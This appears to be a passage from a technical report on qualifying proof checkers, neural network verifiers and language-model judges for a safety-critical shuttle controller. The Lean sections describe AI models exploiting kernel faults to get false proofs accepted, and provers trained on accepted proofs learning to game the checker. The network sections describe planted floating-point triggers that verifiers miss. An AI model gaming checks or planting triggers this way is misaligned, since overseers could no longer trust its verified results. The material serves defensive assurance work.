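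Running both nanoda and lean4lean would probably have caught each of these, but nanoda alone would have missed the third and lean4lean alone the first. The third is the most worrying because nanoda, a separate program, made the same mistake.

In the Arena, nine of 36 entries wrongly accept at least one of 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accept the same one. (The six come from about four projects, since some entries are variants of each other.) The nine tend to fail on the hardest rules, so here too the errors are far from independent.

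The Collatz "disproof" passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, which had unrelated faults. The official kernel skipped one expression entirely, and the proof put an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and Bailey's current version had the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

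This undermines the arithmetic for two checkers with independent errors, because a prover that has found a fault in each can sometimes build a single proof that exploits both faults. DO-330's condition about common errors would not rule this out, since the two checkers have no error in common.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) therefore advises anyone who must handle malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. It also promises investment in more testing and more independent checkers. Running several checkers takes little processor time. By the Arena's measure, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda 16, and the fastest entry about one.

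### Comparing statements

An AI model could prove a different statement from the one it was asked to prove. With comparator, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and the tool accepts only a proof of that statement.

The comparison has to include the definitions that the statement depends on. Otherwise the model could substitute a different controller, as it could in an LFSC proof file.

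This process doesn't test whether the trusted statement expresses the intended requirement. If a person mistakenly writes the braking requirement with natural numbers, comparator will still confirm that the AI model proved the worthless version. Lean's parser and elaborator also stay in the trusted base because they interpret the trusted file, though that file may be only a few pages long and a person can inspect how Lean interpreted it.

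### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

Because lean4lean is written in Lean, Carneiro can also prove theorems about it. He reported in 2024 that lean4lean could check all of Mathlib, ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the C++ kernel, and had a correctness proof for some of its parts.

The July fault was also in lean4lean because its treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's. The partial proof of lean4lean covers other parts of the program, so it could not expose the fault.

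MetaRocq is a comparable project for Rocq. Its developers described Rocq's core logic within Rocq and proved a type checker for much of it correct. They had to assume one central property of the logic, that every calculation ends. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong cannot prove its own consistency. For Lean, Carneiro had earlier worked from outside the logic, showing that it is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms is.

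A proof about a checker's source code also does not cover the compiler. CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, solves this problem. Researchers have used it to build the SAT checkers and also Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose kernel they proved sound down to the machine code. This was feasible because Candle's logic is much simpler than Lean's. The processor, the description of the logic, and the link between the theorem and the shuttle still need separate evidence.

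### When the prover looks for faults

Tests and records of past use are good evidence about a proof checker if future proofs resemble past ones. Proofs from an AI model may not resemble them if developers train the model by rewarding accepted proofs. A false proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a real one, and training makes whatever earned a reward more frequent. Training can therefore lead the model to write definitions that ordinary source code cannot produce, which a human mathematician has no reason to write.

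Even without such training, a checker with a very low error rate is likely to accept a bad proof after enough attempts. If each bad proof has a chance p of passing, the probability that at least one of N independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is again about 63 per cent when p is one in a million and N is a million. Under the statistics used for confidence from use, a checker would have to reject about 300 million bad proofs without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is below 1 per cent for a million attempts. The Arena has 97 bad proofs, and even if they were a random sample, rejecting all of them would show only that the false acceptance rate is at most about 3 per cent, at the same confidence level.

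People wrote them to exercise particular rules, so they are not a random sample. They are far better than 97 random errors at exposing known kinds of fault, but they provide little evidence about unknown kinds.

The formula also treats a false acceptance as a random event, which is misleading for a program that always gives the same verdict on the same file. It is more realistic to ask whether the installed version has a fault that a proof can reach, and whether the prover will find it before the developers do. Every version before 4.34.0 is now known to have such a fault. An AI model that can read the kernel's source code can search for it deliberately.

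The cases so far show that current models can find such faults and turn them into accepted proofs, but not that a prover will do this unprompted. OpenAI's models were taking part in deliberate testing, and one agent then produced two different exploits from a single fault. Trail of Bits was reviewing code. It is unclear what instructions the model had in the Collatz case.

A good reply to this worry is that a kernel is small enough to repair thoroughly, and each repair removes a fault for good. Models that find faults can also help the developers, as Selsam's did. After the September repairs, the developers added checks in places where no fault was known, capped the size of the numbers that the kernel will compute, and stopped Lean from building with older versions of its arithmetic library, GMP, whose bugs could cause unsound results. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, independent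 kernels still work, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct faults, and only users with an outdated nanoda were exposed to both.

This is less convincing for a release decision than for mathematics. A false theorem does little harm before someone withdraws it, but the shuttle may already be carrying passengers by the time the kernel is repaired. To reduce this risk, the operator should keep every accepted proof and check it again after each kernel repair, which takes little computing time. It should also treat any proof that one kernel accepts and another rejects as an incident to investigate, since attempted exploits will often cause such a disagreement and ordinary proofs seldom should.

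With those precautions and two current kernels, Lean is probably good enough for a controller that also goes through ordinary testing. The record of summer 2026 is too recent to justify the same confidence when the proof is the only safeguard.

### Draft operational requirements for a Lean checker

Under DO-330, a project would begin by writing down what the tool must do. Jason Rute (2025) posted a similar list on the Lean developers' forum. He wanted a checker that traces axioms, compares theorem statements and resists every known exploit that uses tactics, macros or other user code. He would accept a checker that wrongly rejects some proofs, as long as it never wrongly accepts one.

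For the shuttle, the requirements could be as follows:

1. The checker shall accept a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules in a named specification of Lean's logic.
2. The checker shall reject any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list.
3. The checker shall reject any proof whose statement, or any definition that the statement uses, differs from the trusted copy.
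4. The checker shall not run any code that arrives with the proof.
5. The checker shall report acceptance, rejection and failure to finish as three different results.
6. The checker shall give the same verdict on the same file, whatever it has checked before.

Engineers could test the second and third almost completely by submitting proofs with forbidden axioms under various names, and by changing the statement and its definitions one at a time. To test the fifth, they would need damaged and oversized files. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page shows why the fifth is worth writing down. The site's setup for nanoda reports every failure as a rejection. Rejecting the proof after a crash is safe, but nobody would notice the crash, which might be the first sign of an exploitable memory error.

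Tests for the fourth can include a proof file that tries to write to the disk, though a review of the design is better evidence. The sixth is easy to test by repeating ordinary proofs and changing their order. Such tests would probably have missed the September fault in which a comparison depended on earlier ones, because only a specially built input triggered it.

The first requirement matters most and is the hardest to test. The Arena's invalid proofs test many of the rules individually, but no finite set can cover all their combinations. Testing also needs a specification, and Breitner (2026) wrote in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the one for external checkers is not clear, and asked whether it is simply the official kernel with all its odd behaviour. The site now accepts either verdict on 30 corner cases. If the official kernel is its own specification, it meets the first requirement by definition,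 even where it has faults.

At TQL-4, the developer would also have to document functions that the project does not use. One is the debug.skipKernelTC option, which makes Lean skip the kernel's check.

Updates may be the biggest practical difficulty. Lean 4.33.0 contained 208 changes, and version 4.34.0, five weeks later, contained another 159. A project can avoid requalifying its tool by freezing it, but a project that had frozen Lean in June 2026 would have kept all eight faults. It would be easier to qualify only a small external checker that reads exported proofs and leave the rest of Lean unqualified. The project could then ignore most of each release and requalify only when the checker was repaired, using a procedure prepared in advance so that the work takes days.

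## Verifiers for neural networks

So far the shuttle's controller has been ordinary program code. A developer might instead train a neural network for the job. There would then be no readable rules to translate into logic, only numerical parameters set by training. Neural network verifiers try to prove that such a network's output stays within bounds for every input in some region. Most give a verdict without a proof that another program could check, so a project would have to trust the verifier itself.

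### Bounds on a network of three neurons

A query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as

for every x in C, h(x) > 0

C is the input region, and h(x) is positive exactly when the network's output for x is acceptable. In the usual test case, C contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, and h(x) is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

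A very small braking controller could have two inputs, the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and three neurons:

- a = max(0, d − 2)
- b = max(0, v + d − 3)
- y = a − b

The maximum in a and b is the ReLU rule, under which a neuron outputs 0 if its total is negative. The shuttle accelerates if y is positive and brakes if it is negative. We consider inputs with d from 0 to 4 and v from 4 to 6. With the half-second delay and the deceleration of 2 metres per second squared assumed earlier, the shuttle needs 6 metres to stop even from 4 metres per second. This is more than the largest d, so y should be negative everywhere in this region.

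The simplest method carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. d − 2 lies between −2 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
2. v + d − 3 lies between 1 and 7, and so does b.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 7 = −7 and at most 2 − 1 = 1.

The upper bound is positive, so the method cannot prove the property, although the property is true. The bound is loose because a reaches 2 only when d is 4, while b falls to 1 only when d is 0, and the method ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same d. Splitting the region at d = 2 solves the problem:

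| Part of the region | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| d from 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 5 | −5 to −1 |
| d from 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 7 | −7 to −1 |

An incomplete verifier may stop after the first pass and return "unknown". A complete verifier can prove every true property given enough time, usually by splitting further or passing the query to a solver. This can take very long because the problem is NP-complete (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Stronger methods carry formulas forward instead of numbers. In the lower row of the table, y is (d − 2) − (v + d − 3), which simplifies to 1 − v, so it is at most −3.

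Completeness makes a verifier more useful, but safety depends on its soundness.

### False verdicts

The early evidence against these tools concerned rounding. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's verdicts and constructed networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation solvers inside some verifiers. When Szász and colleagues retested this network, it still defeated three of the eight setups for which they report a result.

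A later fault, unrelated to rounding attacks, appeared in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The verifier Marabou reported that every property in a set about vision transformers held. (Vision transformers apply the type of network behind current language models to images.) These verdicts were unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Cross-checking between tools offered little protection, since no competitor had found a counterexample to any property in the set.

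Zhou and colleagues therefore made networks whose counterexamples they already knew. They picked a random point near the edge of each region and trained the network to give a wrong answer there and correct answers everywhere else. Then they attacked each network with strong search methods, one of which made 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that the search missed. This left 206 in 26 small networks. A verifier that answers "holds" for any of these regions has a fault. The percentages they report work out as follows:

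| Verifier | Regions tested | False "holds" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used a library called auto_LiRPA. Some networks contain layers that replace each small patch of an image by its average. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and silently computed wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's false verdicts is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

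The clean results for PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou are less impressive than they look, because neither tool could read the vision transformers and a verifier that often returns "unknown" has few chances to be wrong. On the simplest image networks, PyRAT proved 25 per cent of the ordinary properties, while the better α,β-CROWN setting proved 45 per cent.

### What the 2026 competition measured

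VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 entrants and 3,373 queries in its main track. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and an incorrect result lost 150. α,β-CROWN won with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, settling 94 per cent of the queries. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 queries settled. Its two developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, write it in two months.

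The organisers also count penalised results. Vibecheck had none, α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a new tool, Agate, had 955. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false acceptances. Agate's developer blames its penalties on a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

A low count of penalised results is also weak evidence of soundness, because the organisers treat a "holds" verdict as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples the input region, searches around the most extreme outputs, and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and had only two penalised results in all. A team that chose its verifier by competition record could not tell such a tool from one that proves its answers.

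Queries with known answers are better evidence. One set in the competition encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable and half not, so the correct verdicts follow from how the proposer built them. Another set is a version of SoundnessBench, in which every property was false in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). This makes faults easy to spot, but developers also know in advance which verdict to avoid. The 2026 version has planted counterexamples in only some of its queries.

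### The network on the chip

All these verdicts apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but processors round their results, so a running network's output depends on the number format and even on the order of additions. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store exactly, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The software library, the processor and the number of inputs processed together can all change the order.

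Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. To show the difference, they added a trigger to a network that classifies handwritten digits. One such trigger is a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The neuron's output determines whether the network classifies images correctly. The version designed to fail in 32-bit arithmetic classifies 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit.

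They made three further networks that react to the order of additions, ran them in eight settings, and gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten setups:

| Trigger | Settings in which the network misbehaved | Verifier setups that missed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | whichever format the designers chose | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
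| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easy trigger, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when the same library on the same graphics processor processed ten images at a time instead of one. The hardest trigger did not fire in any setting, so it shows a weakness in the verifiers but does not demonstrate harm in practice.

Nobody would train such a neuron by accident. Ordinary rounding changes an output slightly, and a project can allow for it by proving the property with a margin. In the small controller, y is at most −1, and rounding would shift it by less than a millionth. A margin doesn't protect against a planted trigger, because the network turns a tiny difference in arithmetic into a very different answer. If an AI model chose the parameters, the operator would need some reason to believe that the model had not planted a trigger.

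In aviation, DO-178C partly addresses this problem by keeping hardware tests even when formal proofs replace most other tests. Hardware tests would expose the number-format trigger almost immediately, since the network gets nearly every image wrong when the trigger is active. But they would have to use the exact operational configuration. If a team tested images one at a time but processed ten at a time in service, it would have tested a different function from the one it deployed. Tests would probably also miss a trigger that required both a specific chip and a specific rare input.

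A verifier can be sound for a deployed network if the processor always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. Szász and colleagues say this about verifiers that propagate bounds, and think practical soundness will need strong assumptions of this kind. A controller on a simple single-threaded processor could meet these assumptions. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows.

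The competition has also had to choose a processor. Since 2026 the organisers have checked each counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of a standard library. If the input meets the specification exactly but the output violates it only within a tolerance of one in 10,000, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, and a tool that answered "holds" loses none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but that they still depend on the implementation.

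### Marabou's proofs

As with model checkers, anyone can replay a reported violation, but a "holds" verdict needs a certificate covering the whole input region. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds such certificates to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with linear arithmetic.

For the small controller, a certificate would assume the opposite of the property, y ≥ 0, and derive a contradiction in each case. Neuron b is always active in this region, so only a needs a split:

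| Case | Formula for y | Inequalities to add | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 2, so a = 0 | 3 − v − d | y ≥ 0, v ≥ 4, d ≥ 0 | y + v + d is 3 but must be at least 4 |
| d ≥ 2, so a = d − 2 | 1 − v | y ≥ 0, v ≥ 4 | y + v is 1 but must be at least 4 |

Each row is a leaf of a proof tree. The certificate records the splits and, for each leaf, the multipliers to use when adding the inequalities (here they are all 1). The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. For one leaf, checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries and the length of the fractions, according to the preprint *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). Total checking time depends mainly on the number of leaves, which can double with each neuron that needs a split. Proof size could be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof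 Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports results for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 queries, with what its developers call mild overhead. The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per certificate. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 per cent of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver handled the rest. The best tools in the 2026 competition proved 139 of 186 queries about the same networks and refuted the other 47, so Marabou's certificates probably cover most of the true properties.

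However, qualifying Marabou's checker instead of Marabou would be a poor choice, because the checker is written in C++ and itself uses floating-point arithmetic. It might accept a sum that looks like a contradiction only because of rounding. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports this problem and recommends writing an exact checker in a functional programming language and proving it sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents such a checker for Marabou's proof trees, written in Imandra, a functional language with its own theorem prover.

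Even an exact checker can miss errors made before the proof starts. The 2022 version of Marabou simplified each query before it began to record a proof, so a fault in the simplification could lead to a valid proof about the wrong query. Kind 2's developers tried to remove the same danger with a second translator.

Few neural network verifiers produce proofs as of 2026. Marabou did not enter the competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from every tool as a "longer term goal". *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making proofs smaller, and NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking them.

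### Limits of scale

Verifiers that only propagate bounds can handle far larger networks than those with published certificates. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that they had succeeded on networks with up to a million neurons. That is more than 3,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its queries let only a single pixel vary.

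The vision transformers are a better comparison for language models, and they had at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, used few layers because transformers are hard to verify. These small transformers classify only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. AI companies now seldom publish the size of their frontier models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 2.3 million times as many as the largest of these vision transformers.

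Faster computers alone are unlikely to close such a gap. Even for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5 per cent of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each. The most accurate of the six classified 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60 per cent that small changes to the image would not make the classification wrong.

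It is also unclear what the query should be for a language model. One set of queries in the competition comes close by testing whether a classifier still recognises a question, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, when someone rewords it. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters and reads 30 numbers that a language model has computed from the sentence. The proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for known rewordings. It does not cover the language model, so a new rewording might fall outside the box. The queries also do not describe a harmful answer.

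### Qualifying a network verifier

Used on the shuttle's controller, a network verifier would get the same grades as the proof checker in earlier sections: TQL-5 or TQL-4 in aviation, TCL3 for a car if nothing else would catch its errors, and T2 under the current IEC 61508. The operational requirements might include these:

1. The verifier shall answer "holds" only if the property is true of the network as the shuttle's processor computes it, in a named number format and order of operations.
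2. The verifier shall refuse any network with a type of layer, or a setting of a layer, outside an approved list.
3. The verifier shall accompany every "violated" verdict with an input that violates the property on the shuttle's processor.
4. The verifier shall never report a timeout, a crash or an inconclusive bound as "holds".

The third and fourth requirements are easy to test. The second would have led testers to try overlapping patches in an averaging layer, where they would have found the fault in auto_LiRPA. None of the ten setups that Szász and colleagues tested meets the first, because each missed at least two of the triggers. A project could replace the first requirement with one about exact arithmetic, but it would then need separate evidence about rounding and planted neurons.

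A test suite would need false properties with hidden counterexamples for every approved layer and setting, true properties with little margin, and networks with triggers. SoundnessBench is a good start, but it has only 206 regions. Even if these were a random sample, passing all of them would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that a verifier wrongly accepts at most about 1.5 per cent of such regions. IEC 61508 would not require even this test for a T2 tool.

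Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer might try to reach TCL1 by running two verifiers and comparing their verdicts. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same false verdicts because they share a library, even though different universities develop them, so comparing the two would have missed these errors. Either would have difficulty meeting TQL-4 under DO-330, because both are research tools that change each year.

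For a controller with a few hundred ReLU neurons, checking proofs is the better approach. The project could use any version of Marabou to find the proof and qualify only a small checker that uses exact arithmetic. The checker should read the parameters from the same file that the shuttle loads, so that it doesn't check a proof about a network changed by an earlier simplification. Using fixed-point arithmetic with a proven limit on the rounding error would then extend the proof to the network as it runs on the processor.

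## Language models and other learned systems as verification tools

A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, can also do the checking. A language model can review the controller's code, grade a proof written in English, or judge whether a formal statement in Lean is faithful, meaning it says the same thing as an English requirement.

The shuttle team will be most tempted to use a model for the third job. Lean's comparator can confirm that the AI model proved exactly the statement in a trusted file, but someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses "never accelerate when an obstacle is within stopping distance". A person can do this for one requirement, but a team with thousands of requirements would be glad to leave it to a model.

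### Provers and judges

In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) applies the usual rule to AI-based tools: the need for qualification depends on whether someone fully and independently verifies the output. A language model that writes proofs therefore raises no new qualification question and can go unqualified, because a fixed checker tests everything it submits. The same model may need demanding qualification when it acts as a judge, for example of what a theorem means, because its verdict stands unless someone repeats the work.

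The main difficulty is checking the judge's approvals. When the judge rejects a statement, it can often give a reason that a fixed program can test. For example, it might reject the shuttle's specification for using natural numbers and give the distances 5 and 12, and Lean can confirm that 5 − 12 evaluates to 0. A program can't test an approval this way, because the English requirement has no formal meaning to compare with the Lean statement.

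### How often a judge is wrong

*ProofPatch* (2026) measured a language model's verdicts against the labels in sets of mathematical statements and their Lean versions. The model gave a readable verdict on 1,487 of them and agreed with the label 84.5 per cent of the time. The published rates work out to roughly these counts:

| Label | Judge flagged the statement | Judge passed the statement |
|---|---|---|
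| Unfaithful | 792 | 116 |
| Faithful | 114 | 465 |

The judge passed about one in eight of the unfaithful statements. One in five of the statements it passed was unfaithful, but that share is high because most statements in the test set were unfaithful. If only one in 100 statements in the set were unfaithful, fewer than two in 1,000 of the passed statements would be.

That is more encouraging, but it assumes one attempt per requirement. An AI model that writes both the formal statement and the proof, and revises the statement whenever the judge rejects it, gets several attempts. If each unfaithful statement has a one-in-eight chance of passing and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five such statements passes is about even.

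The judge did worse on harder mathematics. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements, but only 40 of those flags were correct. It therefore raised false alarms on at least 37 per cent of the faithful statements in that group, compared with about 20 per cent over the whole set. Reviewers may stop reading the alarms carefully if about half of them are false.

*ProofPatch* also used Lean's kernel to look for proof that a statement was false or that its hypotheses contradicted each other. This check found 47 such statements, seven of which the judge had passed. Five of those seven were labelled unfaithful. The other two, versions of a textbook exercise, were labelled faithful although both are false when n is 0. Rejecting all 47 statements raised the share of unfaithful statements caught only from 87.2 to 87.8 per cent. Most unfaithful statements are presumably not false or contradictory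 but just different from what someone meant, like the braking specification that allows coasting, which no kernel would reject.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks on the grounds that no single one establishes faithfulness. One model compares the Lean statement directly with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments, which might reveal the intended meaning. The paper also uses a numerical check and, once a proof exists, a check that the proof is not vacuous. A serious mismatch in any check blocks automatic acceptance. This should catch more errors than one judge would, though both English comparisons depend on language models, which could misread natural-number subtraction in the same way.

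The judge also needs English descriptions from an independent source. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a collection of 1,864 Lean items, 1,834 of which had English descriptions written by the AI system that generated the Lean. Comparing the two therefore showed mainly whether that system's outputs were consistent with each other. The shuttle's judge should receive the requirement from the people who wrote it, never from a comment the AI model placed above its own theorem.

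### Stating what a judge must do

Qualification normally starts with a complete specification of the tool's intended behaviour. The rules of the logic supply most of this specification for a proof checker. For a judge, the obvious requirement is "The judge shall reject any statement whose meaning differs from the English requirement." Engineers cannot use this sentence to work out the right verdict on a new case, because they would still have to decide whether the meanings differ.

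Rubrics make the task more definite. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) has a judge grade each translation from 0 to 10 and accepts it only if the code compiles and the grade is at least 9. *FaithSieve* (2026), which grades informal proofs by turning their steps into Lean, separately scores criteria such as whether the objects are the same and whether each implication runs in the right direction. It accepts a statement only if the total and every critical score exceed a threshold, so a low score for a reversed implication leads to rejection even when the total is high.

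Separate scores are easier to test than one overall grade, since an engineer can reverse an implication in a proof and see whether the relevant score falls. But a rubric covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and the scores still depend on how the judge applies it.

A project can also reduce the judge's work by using exact tools for whatever they can settle. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean checks whether a statement compiles, and for some statements a method called BEq certifies that two formal versions are equivalent. Judges and human reviewers then compare the formal statements with the English.

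### Repeatable results from a fixed version

DO-330 expects a project to explain how it ensures that a tool is deterministic. A language model produces its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

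Many studies do not try to make their results repeatable. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) put its question once to each of two judges, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the vendors' default temperature and reasoning settings. A project could set the temperature to zero, but it would also have to fix the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Rounding affects language models as it does other neural networks, and if two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in batch size can reverse their order and alter the verdict.

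With all of these fixed, a judge can give the same verdict on the same input every time. Olivier Charrier of Wind River, an embedded software company, therefore overstates the point in *AI-Based Tooling* (2026) when he describes AI results as always probabilistic and not deterministic. But a repeatable judge can still make the same error every time, and its verdict can change when someone renames a variable.

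Voting across repeated runs helps only with errors that vary between runs. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) runs its judge three times at a temperature of 0.2 and treats a formalization as unfaithful if at least two runs label it so. If each run missed one unfaithful statement in eight and the errors were independent, the vote would miss about one in 23. If the model misunderstood the same statements every time, the vote would still miss one in eight.

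Freezing the version is easier for a team that has the model's weights (its trained parameters). The team can archive them with the software, the settings and the prompt, which is also part of the tool. A team that uses a vendor's hosted model controls only the prompt. Verdicts can also go out of date even if the judge stays the same. If someone edits the definition of stopping distance in the Lean files, the theorem's meaning may change even though its text doesn't, and the judge has to examine it again.

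### Tests and development records

Nobody can specify every correct verdict, so a project would probably use a statistical acceptance test, in which the judge passes if its error rate on a sample stays below an agreed limit. The judge in *ProofPatch* missed 116 of 908 unfaithful statements, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is at most about 15 per cent. To show a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a judge would have to reject about 3,000 unfaithful statements without missing any. A proof checker would need the same number of correct rejections.

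The test reflects real use only if its sample resembles the project's own statements. Mathematical exercises are a poor substitute for braking requirements, which involve units, delays and sensor ranges. An AI model that learns from the judge's verdicts will also produce statements unlike those in any earlier sample.

Reliable labels also take a lot of human work. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* sensibly shows annotators the formalizations in random order and hides any judge's verdict and the method that produced each formalization. But it finalized its judge's prompt only after measuring the judge's agreement with the annotators, so the agreement rates may overstate how well the judge agrees with people. A qualification test should use statements that nobody consulted while writing the prompt.

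The assumption about development records is the hardest of these to maintain. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but no part of a language model corresponds to a requirement such as "reject natural-number subtraction". EASA points out that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it. Records of both would show what the developer did, but they would not explain a particular verdict, and an outside vendor may not share them.

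Aviation researchers have met the same obstacle with learned components on aircraft. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposes treating the trained model as a set of detailed software requirements. Testing the model could then meet most of the verification objectives for those requirements, but traceability and coverage would remain open questions.

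A language model acting as a judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation might not describe how the model reached it. The explanation is more useful as a list of claims for someone to check.

### Attempts to classify and qualify AI tools

In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) compare the steps of building a learned system with the tool classes in DO-330 and in DO-200B, the aviation standard for processing aeronautical data. They propose extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage training data and tools that train models. This makes sense because a fault in a training program, like one in a code generator, can end up in the aircraft. They also suggest using qualified tools to make up for some known gaps in the verification of learned systems. The paper covers tools that help build and verify a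 learned product, so it doesn't settle how to qualify a learned system that does the verifying.

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) describes a toolchain in which AI tools design the software, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews under ISO 26262. Slotosch, who earlier worked on the analysis of the 37-tool automotive chain, classifies every AI tool and adds conventional checks, such as static analysis and test coverage measurement, so that only a few human interventions remain.

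This concept should work better for AI-written code than for AI reviews. Static analysis can expose an error in the code, and coverage measurements can show that the tests did not run part of it. Neither would reveal that an AI reviewer overlooked a missing requirement. Slotosch describes the concept as mainly theoretical and says there is no practical experience with it.

Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to study language models in safety-critical engineering. They found risks in how engineers interact with a model and in the model's behaviour. They recommend validation practices and training for engineers, but call for further research on whether these work. Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate an AI tool's rates of false positives and false negatives, or explain its decisions. He concludes that until the qualification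 standards change, a person has to stay in the loop.

None of these works reports a learned judge that completed qualification.

### How the standards treat AI

Committees in all three industries are writing documents specifically about AI, most of them about AI inside the product.

For general industry, the third edition of IEC 61508 sorts software into technology classes. Broadly, existing safety standards are adequate for class I, class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a draft scope for the software part, relates these classes to the term "artificial intelligence". Another BSI draft scope says the standard applies directly to class I, but to class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate AI specification. A language model would be class II at best, because the usual methods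 of design review and traceability do not work on it. IEC (2026) describes the AI content of the new edition's general requirements as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance, so the detailed rules will be in other documents.

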